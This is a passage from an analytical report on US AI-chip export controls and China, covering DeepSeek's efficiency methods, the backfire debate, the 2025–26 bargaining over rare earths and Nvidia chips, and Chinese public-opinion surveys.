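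The second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. As a model writes an answer, it keeps a record of each earlier token so that it can refer back to them all when choosing the next word. DeepSeek's method stores this record in compressed form, and the model learns during training how to compress and unpack it. Each chip can then handle longer texts or more users. Zhao and colleagues compared V3 with two dense models that anyone could also download, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

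| Model | Parameters used per token | Training calculations per token | Memory per earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

V3's main training run took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations (250 billion per token for 14.8 trillion tokens), twelve times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. A dense model of Llama's size would have needed ten times as many as V3 to train on the same text.

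The engineers also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed. Because 8 bits cannot represent very large and very small values together, the engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale. Nvidia's chips also rounded the running totals too roughly, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the engineers moved the totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

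The last method concerned traffic between chips. The experts in each layer were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel constantly, and the chips would otherwise have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip calculates for one batch while the data for another is in transit. It also restricted each token's eight experts to at most four servers, so the token crosses the slow network between servers at most four times instead of up to eight. Faster links inside each server then pass on the copies. The engineers wrote this code in low-level instructions, beneath Nvidia's usual software, and set aside part of every chip to run it.

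### The best case for the backfire claim

DeepSeek's own engineers supply the strongest evidence that the controls spurred innovation. Zhao and colleagues write that Nvidia slowed the H800's links "for regulatory compliance", and they present DualPipe and the four-server limit as ways to cope with the slower links. They also avoided a standard method of splitting one calculation across several chips because it needs fast links. The team published its solutions, and Chinese developers can go on using the software long after the H800 is obsolete.

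The argument also applies to the number of chips. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory join 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say it installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". A company with eight times as many chips would have had less need to economise, so the shortage may also have encouraged the 8-bit arithmetic, which is unrelated to the links between chips.

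Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued within days of the market crash that the controls forced Chinese engineers to use chips sparingly, while American companies had little reason to because they could keep adding more. It predicted that China would inevitably make leading chips of its own, and would then have both the chips and the better methods.

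The engineering history only partly supports the claim that the controls led to DeepSeek's methods. The mixture-of-experts design saved the most computing, but researchers had published large models of this kind by 2021. It also increases traffic between chips, which was the H800's weak point, so a team designing around that weakness would have avoided it. Multi-head latent attention saves memory, which Nvidia had not reduced on the H800. Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had studied how attention methods evolved and wanted to design an alternative. Nvidia had supported 8-bit training for some time, and the rounding problem in low-precision training affected its whole generation of chips, including the H100.

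The communication methods are therefore the only clear response to the American rule. They mostly recovered performance that H100 owners already had, although DeepSeek reports that DualPipe also helps on systems without heavy traffic. The controls may have had a wider effect by making chips scarce, but the evidence for this is indirect, since nobody knows how hard the same engineers would have worked on efficiency with 16,000 chips.

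### The dispute over what R1 proved

Gregory Allen of CSIS concedes that limited hardware steered Chinese researchers towards methods suited to the H800, but denies that it made them interested in efficiency. American laboratories were pursuing efficiency too, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with fast, efficient computing before the controls, because its traders made money by being faster than their rivals.

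RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that for twelve years, better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. That is 18 halvings, or a factor of 262,000. Chip performance per dollar has also doubled every two years. If a model of GPT-4's standard cost $100 million to train when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, these two trends would have cut the cost to about $9 million by December 2024. The $100 million starting figure is loose, but the calculation suggests that V3 was modestly ahead of the trend, by less than the share prices implied.

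RAND also argues that if scarcity produced better research, the start-ups with the fewest chips would lead the field. This rebuts only the simplest version of the backfire claim, that the fewer chips a team has, the better its research. The claim could still hold if some scarcity led a well-funded team to do better work, and DeepSeek was well funded.

The argument about timing is stronger. DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the controls and trained V3 on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed. RAND says that if Washington had banned the H800 from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use chips like the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. V3's 57-day training run would have taken more than a year on 2,048 of those chips. The ban on high-bandwidth memory was also delayed. News of it emerged in July 2024, five months before it took effect, and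 Chinese companies stockpiled.

CSIS's most important objection is that the backfire claim leaves out what China might have done with unrestricted access to chips. Before the controls, leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones, and Allen thinks China might be ahead by now without them. He adds that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each one China did not get went to another customer, usually an American one. Both points concern the lead Sullivan wanted to preserve, and both could be true however capable DeepSeek's engineers are.

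Brookings also criticizes the controls because there is a black market in chips and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. These are good reasons to think the controls leak, but they weaken the claim that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, since the more easily it could get chips, the less its success owes to having too few. Defenders of the controls have a similar problem. They attribute V3 to a loophole that gave DeepSeek the H800, a chip nearly as good as the best, but they also cite DeepSeek's difficulties as proof that the controls were working. Both can be true if the H800 was good enough to train one model but too scarce to do much more, as the 2,000-chip cluster suggests.

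The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, judged the controls by a different standard, the spread of AI through the economy. Its article *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* argues that the controls succeed in making it harder for China to build the largest models, but fail because they push Chinese firms towards cheap models that spread quickly. In less than two months, Chinese companies had put DeepSeek's models into internet services and electric cars, and schools and government offices were using them too.

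Adoption matters economically, but this argument overstates the controls' role in it. Liang said he had cut prices in 2024 because his costs had fallen and he thought everyone should be able to afford AI. Cheap models also need chips to run. After R1's success, DeepSeek suffered repeated outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely ran out of computing capacity. Meanwhile, American firms could apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips, and the four largest buyers of data centres planned to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than the year before.

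V3 and R1 are therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules were badly designed. They also show that a shortage prompted some clever engineering, but not that it left China better off, and DeepSeek's founder did not think it had.

### Liang on the embargo

In July 2024, six months before R1, Liang gave an interview to Lily Yu, who writes for an offshoot of the Chinese business site 36Kr. When she asked whether he planned to raise money, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

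People who defend the controls sometimes read too much into this interview. Liang also estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. In Yu's text, he attributes half of the gap to the design and training of Chinese models and the other half to their less efficient use of data. He was criticising Chinese research, and said DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps. CSIS instead attributes the need for more computing power to using an H800 rather than an H100.

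Liang's remark that the embargo was DeepSeek's main problem weakens both Chinese claims, that the controls failed and that they backfired. If the controls had failed to hold DeepSeek back, he would not have called them its main problem. They may still have backfired, since a firm can learn from a shortage it would rather not have had. But Liang still wanted the chips, though he was well placed to know what his engineers had learned without them.

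Most of those who celebrated R1 in China left out Liang's remark, and none of them explained why. They may have thought it was out of date, as it was six months old and the company had since matched OpenAI. By February 2025 American analysts who wanted stricter controls were also quoting it often, so a Chinese newspaper that repeated it would have helped Washington's case. The remark also contradicted the story of a founder who had beaten the blockade, which Liang, who rarely spoke in public, did not correct. A few Chinese experts did make his point. Li Guojie, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said on 13 February that DeepSeek's success did not reduce the importance of computing power, and that American restrictions still kept the most advanced chipmaking technology out of China's reach.

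Liang returned to the subject in May 2026, in a closed meeting with investors whose transcript leaked that July. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported him saying that China was six to 18 months behind the United States in AI, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. DeepSeek did not comment, but one of its institutional investors confirmed to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the transcript was genuine, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026). Liang had some reason to stress the shortage to investors, whose money could buy more chips. He was also repeating in private, after 16 months of praise for overcoming the embargo, what he had told Yu before that praise began.

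## Bargaining over chips and rare earths, April 2025 to spring 2026

The chip shortage that Liang described became part of a trade war in April 2025. Over the next year Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again, and then offered the much stronger H200. Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that American factories could not easily buy elsewhere. Chinese commentators had a new reason for confidence, because China could now hurt American industry by withholding these metals. Beijing also began to turn down American chips as if it no longer needed them, but in the same months it was asking Washington to relax other chip controls.

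### Tariffs, rare earths and the H20

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced an additional 34% tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China matched it and put 11 American companies on one blacklist and 16 on another, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Manufacturers add two of them, dysprosium and terbium, to strong magnets so that the magnets keep working in hot motors. Magnets containing samarium, another of the seven, withstand still higher temperatures, which makes them useful in aircraft and missiles. China refined about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and nearly all of the heavier ones, so buyers had no quick alternative.

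Export licences suited bargaining better than the gallium ban of December 2024. A ban stops every shipment, but officials who grant licences can decide which customers wait and for how long. The commerce ministry's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) justified the rare earth licensing rule on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, without naming any country or mentioning tariffs. On the same day, *China strikes back with rare earth curbs, new tariffs* (Cheng and Ma, 2025), published in China Daily, called the rule a countermeasure to Trump's "bullying tariffs".

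Nvidia learned on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. In a filing quoted by the investment site TipRanks, the company said US officials saw a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge and that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

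The 2023 rules allowed the H20 because they were based on how fast a chip calculates. The new requirement covered any chip that exchanged data with its memory or with other chips as fast as the H20. That speed matters most when a developer runs a finished model. To produce one token, DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters, or 37 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so fetching them takes about nine thousandths of a second. The arithmetic, about 74 billion operations, takes half a thousandth. (V3 is too big for one H20, but spreading it over several does not change the proportion.) Serving many users at once spreads the fetching time among them, though the chip then also has to read each user's record of earlier tokens. Chinese companies wanted the H20 because it was good at running models despite its slow arithmetic.

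By late April, US tariffs had reached 145% on many Chinese goods and Chinese tariffs 125% on American ones, according to AFP's *Xi says China must 'overcome' AI chip challenges* (2025). On 25 April Xi led the Politburo, the party's top 24 or so officials, in its first study session on AI since 2018. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), credits China with a comprehensive leap in AI. But Xi also told the Politburo that China must "face disparities head-on" and concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software. He did not mention DeepSeek, which had released R1 three months earlier, or claim that the American controls had failed. He also called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, without attaching any condition about chips.

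### Geneva and London

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side cut its 34% tariff to 10% for 90 days and cancelled the increases that had followed. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The United States promised nothing about export controls, and the text does not mention chips. Rare-earth shipments stayed slow after the meeting. Beijing could argue that its promise did not cover the rare-earth rule, because it had never officially called the rule a countermeasure.

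The day after the Geneva statement, the US Commerce Department warned that Huawei's Ascend chips probably fell under American export rules because Huawei had used American technology to develop them, so companies using the chips anywhere might be breaking US law. CSIS's *London Calling* reports that Beijing was frustrated by this guidance, which applied even inside China. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider 2025) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that one Chinese data centre company promptly stopped a small order of Huawei chips. Executives at ByteDance and Tencent, which do a lot of business abroad, worried that buying Ascends would attract American scrutiny. The guidance seems to have deterred a few of Huawei's customers, whereas some people who make the backfire claim say that the controls gave Huawei its customers.

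Washington then responded to the slow rare-earth shipments by restricting exports of jet engines, ethane and chip-design software. Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and negotiators met in London four days later. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said afterwards that China would lift its restrictions on rare earths and the United States would lift some of its recent ones "in a balanced way", according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Later that month he added that the United States would lift its measures only once rare earths started arriving, Fortune (2025) reported. China's commerce ministry confirmed that it would review and approve export applications, according to S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025).

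Beijing may have timed its licences to reward each step in the negotiations. According to Global Trade Alert's list, suppliers to Volkswagen received theirs on 14 May, two days after the Geneva statement. Suppliers to General Motors, Ford and Stellantis received theirs on 6 June, the day after the telephone call, and the magnet maker JL MAG received its licence on 11 June, just after the London talks. With only three dates, the pattern could be a coincidence.

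In July Washington lifted its ban on chip-design software, and China agreed to speed up rare-earth shipments. Beijing had made the United States withdraw a chip control, which China had not achieved with its phones or AI models. But Washington had imposed that control only weeks earlier, in response to the rare-earth delays. The deal restored the access to design software that China had in April and left the older controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines in place.

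### Ren Zhengfei on the front page

On 10 June, while the negotiators were in London, *People's Daily* printed an interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, on its front page. Asked about the American warning on Ascend chips, he said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. He added, in Schneider's translation, "Our single chips are still one generation behind the US." The Chinese text in People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is* (2025) has the same meaning (单芯片还是落后美国一代). Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) overstated the gap as "at least a generation".

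When the reporters later asked about China's advantages in AI, Ren said, "Chip worries are unnecessary." He said stacking and clustering gave results that matched the state of the art. Schneider wondered in a note how this fitted with the earlier answer. The two answers are consistent if the first was about one chip and the second about a large system. Stacking puts several pieces of silicon in one package, and clustering links many packages, as Huawei does in its CloudMatrix 384. That removes the worry only if China can make enough weak chips to match a few strong ones, and Ren said nothing about quantity. He talked at much greater length about basic research, on which Huawei spends about 60 billion of its 180 billion yuan annual research budget. He said China would never catch up with the United States without it.

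The next day China Daily turned this into the backfire claim. *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs* (Ma, 2025) began with industry insiders saying that American restrictions were "ironically catalyzing" Chinese technology. One of them, Xiang Ligang, had predicted in October 2023 that the curbs "could even backfire" and now presented the backfire as having happened. Ma also cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that Huawei's best systems competed with his own. Huang wanted Washington to let him sell more to China, and Schneider notes that data to confirm his claims about Huawei's market share are hard to find. Ren did not credit the American controls with any of Huawei's progress.

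Foreign writers disagreed about why the party's newspaper gave Ren so much space that day. Yang, who runs an advocacy group critical of the party, thought a private businessman could not get such prominence without Xi's approval, and probably his orchestration. That is a reasonable guess, and the timing would have let Beijing tell the negotiators in London that it could manage without American chips. Schneider suspected that the aim was instead to make Washington underestimate Beijing and Huawei, because officials who think Huawei is weak will see less danger in easing controls on the memory and machines it needs. The interview could serve either purpose, since Ren admitted to a gap but said it did not matter.

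### The return of the H20

In July the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again, along with AMD's equivalent chip, and arranged for both companies to give the government 15% of the revenue. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), a study of Chinese-language sources for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, summarises Chinese experts' reactions. Zhang Xin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thought Washington had given way partly because Huawei's Ascend 910C now outperformed the H20, and partly because the ban was hurting Nvidia. Zhang called China's progress in chips irreversible, but conceded that the H20 might temporarily slow the switch to Chinese ones.

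In May, Wang Ning, a researcher at a Chinese commerce ministry institute, argued that Washington was moving from denying China technology to taking customers away from Chinese chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick later described a similar aim. He told CNBC that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, so that Chinese developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, Chinese officials found the remark insulting and looked for ways to stop companies buying the H20.

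On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. Its statement, reported by TRT World (2025), cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied having any such access, Fortune (2025) reported. Lawmakers had indeed proposed tracking functions, but the regulator offered no test or technical finding about the H20. The fuses Nvidia once used to slow the A800 are not evidence of remote access either, because Nvidia blows them permanently at the factory.

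Shen Yi, an outspoken professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote on the same day that an internet company whose core components come from abroad is building a house on someone else's foundation, and that a storm could bring it down however big and beautiful it was. His argument does not depend on there being a hidden switch in the chips, since a letter from the US government had been enough to stop H20 sales in April and another could do so again.

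In the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from buying the H20. According to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the notices were firmest about government and national security work.

On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the controls on high-bandwidth memory relaxed as part of a trade deal. Reuters' *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* adds that those controls hamper Chinese companies' efforts to develop AI chips. One insider told the newspaper that relaxing them "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). The reports rely on anonymous sources, but the request makes sense, since even a better version of Huawei's Ascend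 chip would sit idle much of the time if its memory were slow. The two governments extended the tariff truce by another 90 days from 12 August.

Four people who knew of procurement discussions told Reuters in early September 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025). Two of the four said the companies wanted assurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders and were closely watching its plans for the B30A, a much more powerful chip that Washington had not yet approved.

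The companies were less keen on the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. It cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), and in tests it lagged a banned Nvidia gaming chip that smugglers sold for less than half as much, according to a Reuters story carried by Business Reporter. In mid-September the internet regulator told companies to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Several had said they would buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Demand may have varied among buyers, but Beijing gave up fairly little by refusing the chip.

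Techzine's *China bans big tech companies from buying Nvidia chips* attributes the order to a review in which regulators asked Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers to compare their processors with Nvidia's products for China. The regulators concluded that the Chinese chips matched or beat Nvidia's. An industry insider described a "top-level consensus" that China would have enough domestic supply. This is the period's most direct report of official confidence, though it comes from an unnamed person in industry. The regulators had also chosen an easy comparison, because Nvidia had weakened those products to comply with US export controls.

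That same month China opened a further antitrust investigation of Nvidia and an anti-dumping case against American analog chips, an older type that handles signals such as sound and voltage. A commentator on the nationalist news site Guancha hoped the case would push Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers.

### The Busan truce and the data centres

That autumn the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China's commerce ministry extended its rare-earth controls to more materials and, much as the American chip rules did, to foreign companies' use of them.

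Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and postponed both measures for a year. They made no decision on Blackwell, Nvidia's best generation of chips, and the White House denied planning to let China buy it. A writer in *Yicai*, a state-owned financial newspaper in Shanghai, explained that China had paused its new controls without ending them, and that they would resume after a year unless Beijing decided otherwise.

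Jin Canrong, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, used the occasion to explain why China was standing up to Trump more firmly than in his first term. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, he credited China's growing strength in technology and industry, its discovery that it had "its own cards to play", such as rare earths, and its experience that Trump "bullies the weak and fears the strong". The Busan deal supports his point about rare earths. Washington shelved a rule that would have hurt many Chinese companies. In return, China suspended its October controls and some older measures, including the December 2024 ban on gallium exports to the United States, but it kept the April licensing rule for seven rare earths. The deal gives much less support to his point about technology, because China had nothing in chips that the Americans needed.

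Days after the truce, Reuters reported that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. The ban went further than the August notices because it required projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips they had already installed. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The ban also gave Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals customers who had to buy Chinese chips.

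### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the US government received 25%. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, would go to the United States for testing in an independent laboratory, and the government would charge the 25% as an import tariff when they arrived. On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

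Chinese buyers had reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. American law forbids charging fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The researchers thought it debatable whether the arrangement complied with either. A bill in Congress would have required lawmakers to approve each licence.

Beijing was not in a hurry to buy H200s. Global Trade Alert dates the reported Chinese restriction on purchases to 14 January, the day Trump signed the tariff order. On 24 February the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reported that Chinese officials were encouraging companies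 to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", which suggests that domestic chips could not meet every need.

The orders were still pending when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described a dispute inside the Chinese government, in which leading AI companies wanted the H200 for work that no domestic chip could do, while security officials would accept American chips only as a short-term stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS suggested that buying from Nvidia also means depending on Taiwan, which Beijing would find harder to excuse as a temporary necessity. Triolo noted that the two governments had apparently not reaffirmed the Busan pledge to avoid major escalation.

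### Why Beijing turned the chips down

If Chinese leaders had believed that domestic chips were good enough and plentiful, they could have left Alibaba and ByteDance to buy them. Instead, officials sent notices, cancelled orders and held up deliveries, which suggests that the companies would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Habit may explain part of this preference, since Chinese engineers have written years of software for Nvidia's programming tools and companies may stick with a familiar product after a rival has caught up. But habit doesn't explain Lee's point about work with no domestic substitute, or Beijing's request for memory. Officials probably did think that Chinese chips had become good enough to replace the H20 for many purposes. There is much less sign that they thought Chinese chips could replace the H200.

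China's control of rare earths explains its firmness in trade talks better than any chip does. Although CSIS expected in 2023 that a weak economy would keep China from retaliating more harshly, by October 2025 Beijing was threatening manufacturers around the world. Retaliation was popular at home, and it worked at least twice. But this leverage does not explain why China refused American chips. A country that wanted the chips would use its leverage to get them, and when China did ask for something, it asked for memory.

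Fear of dependence fits the timing of the first refusals, a few weeks after Lutnick's remark, and the emphasis on government work. But if officials had worried only about hidden switches, they would have had little reason to stop an online retailer from testing a workstation chip, or to want American or Korean memory in Huawei's processors. They seem to have been more afraid that companies would come to rely on Nvidia again and then lose access to its chips.

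That fear leads to much the same policy as protecting Huawei, and the memory request is the best evidence for both motives. A government building up its own chipmakers wants to let in foreign inputs and keep out finished foreign chips that compete with theirs, and Beijing's requests and actions fit that aim. The rule that Chinese chip factories should buy half their equipment from domestic suppliers, which Global Trade Alert dates to the end of December, is part of the same policy. This hurts AI developers, who have to wait for chips that Huawei cannot yet make in large enough numbers. So the controls may have backfired on Nvidia without making Chinese AI any better off. Nvidia lost some of its business in this period because of Beijing's orders, after Washington had already let it back in.

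### Confidence as a posture

Duchâtel, who edited the Institut Montaigne study, titled part of his introduction "Self-Confidence Matters, Even as a Posture". He noticed triumphalism about China's own export controls, which Chinese writers presented as proof that their country could now out-escalate the United States, but he reported none about chips. He noted that semiconductors were the only one of the ten priority sectors in the "Made in China 2025" plan where the government had missed its targets. He suspected that people in China kept their doubts from foreigners.

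Chinese sources expressed these doubts fairly openly. Xi mentioned disparities in a speech that Xinhua published, and *People's Daily* put Ren's "one generation behind" on its front page. In September 2025 Li Yan, who directs an institute at the Ministry of State Security's think tank, wrote that China could not "harbor any illusions" about a long contest with the United States. A pseudonymous analyst for a Shenzhen electronics association summed up the effect of the controls as short-term pressure and long-term acceleration (短期承压, 长期加速), a version of the backfire claim that admits present harm. Chinese writers rarely questioned in public whether the policy of self-reliance would succeed.

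A confident posture can still bring results in a negotiation. In July 2025 Washington offered China its fourth-best chip and boasted of getting the Chinese addicted to it. Beijing turned that down, and in December Washington offered its second-best, the H200. Nvidia's lobbying and the 25% payment may explain the better offer, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that refusing had worked. Because refusing the H200 deprived Chinese developers of computing power, it is better evidence than any editorial of what leaders were willing to give up for self-reliance, though it does not show that they thought the loss was small.

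## What surveys show about Chinese confidence, 2025

Three 2025 polls of Chinese adults suggest that the public was more divided in its confidence than the newspapers and bloggers who celebrated DeepSeek implied. The polls' published results include no question on whether the chip controls had failed, so the closest evidence comes from questions about economic strength, retaliation and perceived threats.

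### Perceived strength and the wish to cooperate

Between 25 April and 16 June 2025, interviewers working for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American foreign policy think tank, and the Carter Center, a non-profit founded by former president Jimmy Carter, surveyed 1,002 people in mainland China by calling randomly generated mobile numbers. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 37% thought the United States had the stronger economy, 32% chose China and 31% thought the two were about equal. Among university graduates, 49% put the US economy ahead.

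The interviewers also asked what policy China should follow. Most people (61%) wanted a mix of friendly cooperation and limits on American power, depending on circumstances. Another 23% wanted mainly friendly cooperation, and 15% wanted China to actively limit American power. Limiting American power was more popular among people who thought China had the stronger economy (25%), and friendly cooperation was more popular among those who thought the United States did (32%).

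These figures understate the differences, because each group is also counted in the overall average it is compared with. Of the 15% of people who wanted to limit American power, 8 percentage points came from the 32% who saw China as stronger. The other 7 points came from the remaining 68%, so only about 10% of that group gave this answer. Similarly, 32% of people who saw the United States as stronger wanted friendly cooperation, compared with about 18% of everyone else by the same calculation.

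Gaps of about 15 points are probably not due to chance. The pollsters put the sampling error at 4.12 points either way, after allowing for a design effect of 1.77, which makes their 1,002 interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 566. The 25% figure for the 320 or so people who saw China as stronger has an error of about 6 points.

This is the closest available test of whether confidence makes people less willing to cooperate, because it measured both in the same people. It gives some support to the worry that a China convinced of its own strength would be less interested in agreements with Washington. But the link is only a correlation, and education may explain part of it, since graduates were more likely to see the American economy as stronger and somewhat more likely to see the United States as a friend. People who already dislike the United States may also prefer to think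 it is weak.

The question also concerned the whole economy, so someone could think China's economy stronger and still believe that Huawei will never catch Nvidia. Someone who wants to limit American power could also support a deal on AI accidents, since rivals can try to limit each other's power and still want agreements to prevent accidents, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War. Even among those who thought China's economy stronger, about three-quarters did not choose limiting American power. On military strength, people who thought the United States was ahead were again more likely to favor friendly cooperation (36%), but those who thought China was ahead did not differ significantly from those who saw the two as equal.

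The tariff truce of 12 May fell in the middle of the interviews. The share who wanted friendly cooperation rose from 18% before it to 28% afterwards, and the share who called the United States a friend rose from 13% to 20%. The 10-point rise in support for cooperation is nearly as large as the 14-point gap between those who saw the United States as stronger and everyone else, so the truce may have had almost as much effect within weeks as any effect of confidence. However, people who answered the phone in June may have differed from those who answered in April, and the truce was not the only news in those weeks.

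### Rare earths or chip factories

Only one of the three polls asked about chip controls directly. The Carter Center and Emory University, in Atlanta, surveyed 2,506 adults between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, using the online panel of a Chinese survey company. They filled quotas so that the sample matched the population in age, gender and region. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, report the preferred responses to continued American restrictions on chip exports:

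| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict rare-earth exports | 40% |
| Invest more in China's chip industry | 35% |
| Get round the restrictions through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate directly with the United States | 4% |

Zeller and colleagues suggest that many people would rather hurt the United States than help China's own industry, probably out of frustration. A simpler explanation is that people who chose rare-earth controls may have wanted the quickest way to get the US restrictions lifted. Those controls had just brought Washington into negotiations, and Trump and Xi met in Busan three days after the survey began. More investment may have seemed to add little because the government was already spending heavily on chips.

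The choices also did not include leaving the controls alone, which respondents who believed the controls were harmless, or had backfired to China's benefit, might have chosen. The 21% who favoured third countries presumably still wanted the foreign chips.

The 4% also does not mean that the public had given up on talks. On trade in general, 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced agreement with low tariffs, 29% expected the United States to make great concessions, and 5% expected China to make them. If a new trade war began, 62% wanted their government to retaliate even if that hurt China's economy. Zeller said at a public event that the Chinese public sees itself as living in a "G2 world", according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war*. This confidence in China's bargaining position need not depend on any view of its chips.

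A sense of threat was growing at the same time. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 61% of respondents called the United States a threat to China's national security in a pilot survey of 1,428 people in July and August, and 73% did in the main survey. Yet 68% saw common interests with the United States in technological innovation, and 71% in global security.

Self-reliance was less popular than official speeches might suggest. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, by Dong, Kafura and colleagues, reports that only 18% of respondents in the telephone poll wanted less commerce and more self-reliance, while 60% preferred global free trade. The question did not mention chips, and people may favor open trade in general but want the most sensitive goods made in China.

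### Tsinghua's survey

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has surveyed opinion on security every year since 2023. Its 2025 survey collected 2,000 valid responses online in July and September. The center's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports that 79% of respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13% agreed that it wanted healthy competition. The views most respondents were willing to give a pollster evidently match the official language of containment.

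Respondents also rated 17 threats to China from 1 to 5. "Technological blockade and decoupling" scored 3.28, just behind an international financial crisis (3.30) and well behind strategic competition with the United States (3.60). The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields scored 3.05, and uncontrolled general or superhuman AI scored 2.86. About 44% rated the blockade a high or very high threat, compared with 30% for uncontrolled AI.

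Respondents feared a blockade but were still optimistic. They expected the fastest gains over the next decade in military strength and technological innovation, and people aged 18 to 44 gave both an average score of 4.29 out of 5. Xi had expressed the same mix of fear and confidence at Woodside in 2023.

Some of the center's figures should be treated with caution. It reports that 85% of respondents supported trade countermeasures against the United States, "with 94.78% expressing 'complete support'". The second figure is probably a mistake, because complete support was 49% and 56% in the two groups for which the center gives separate figures. The center also says that one of its main objectives is to explain China's policy positions to foreigners.

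### Experiments with news

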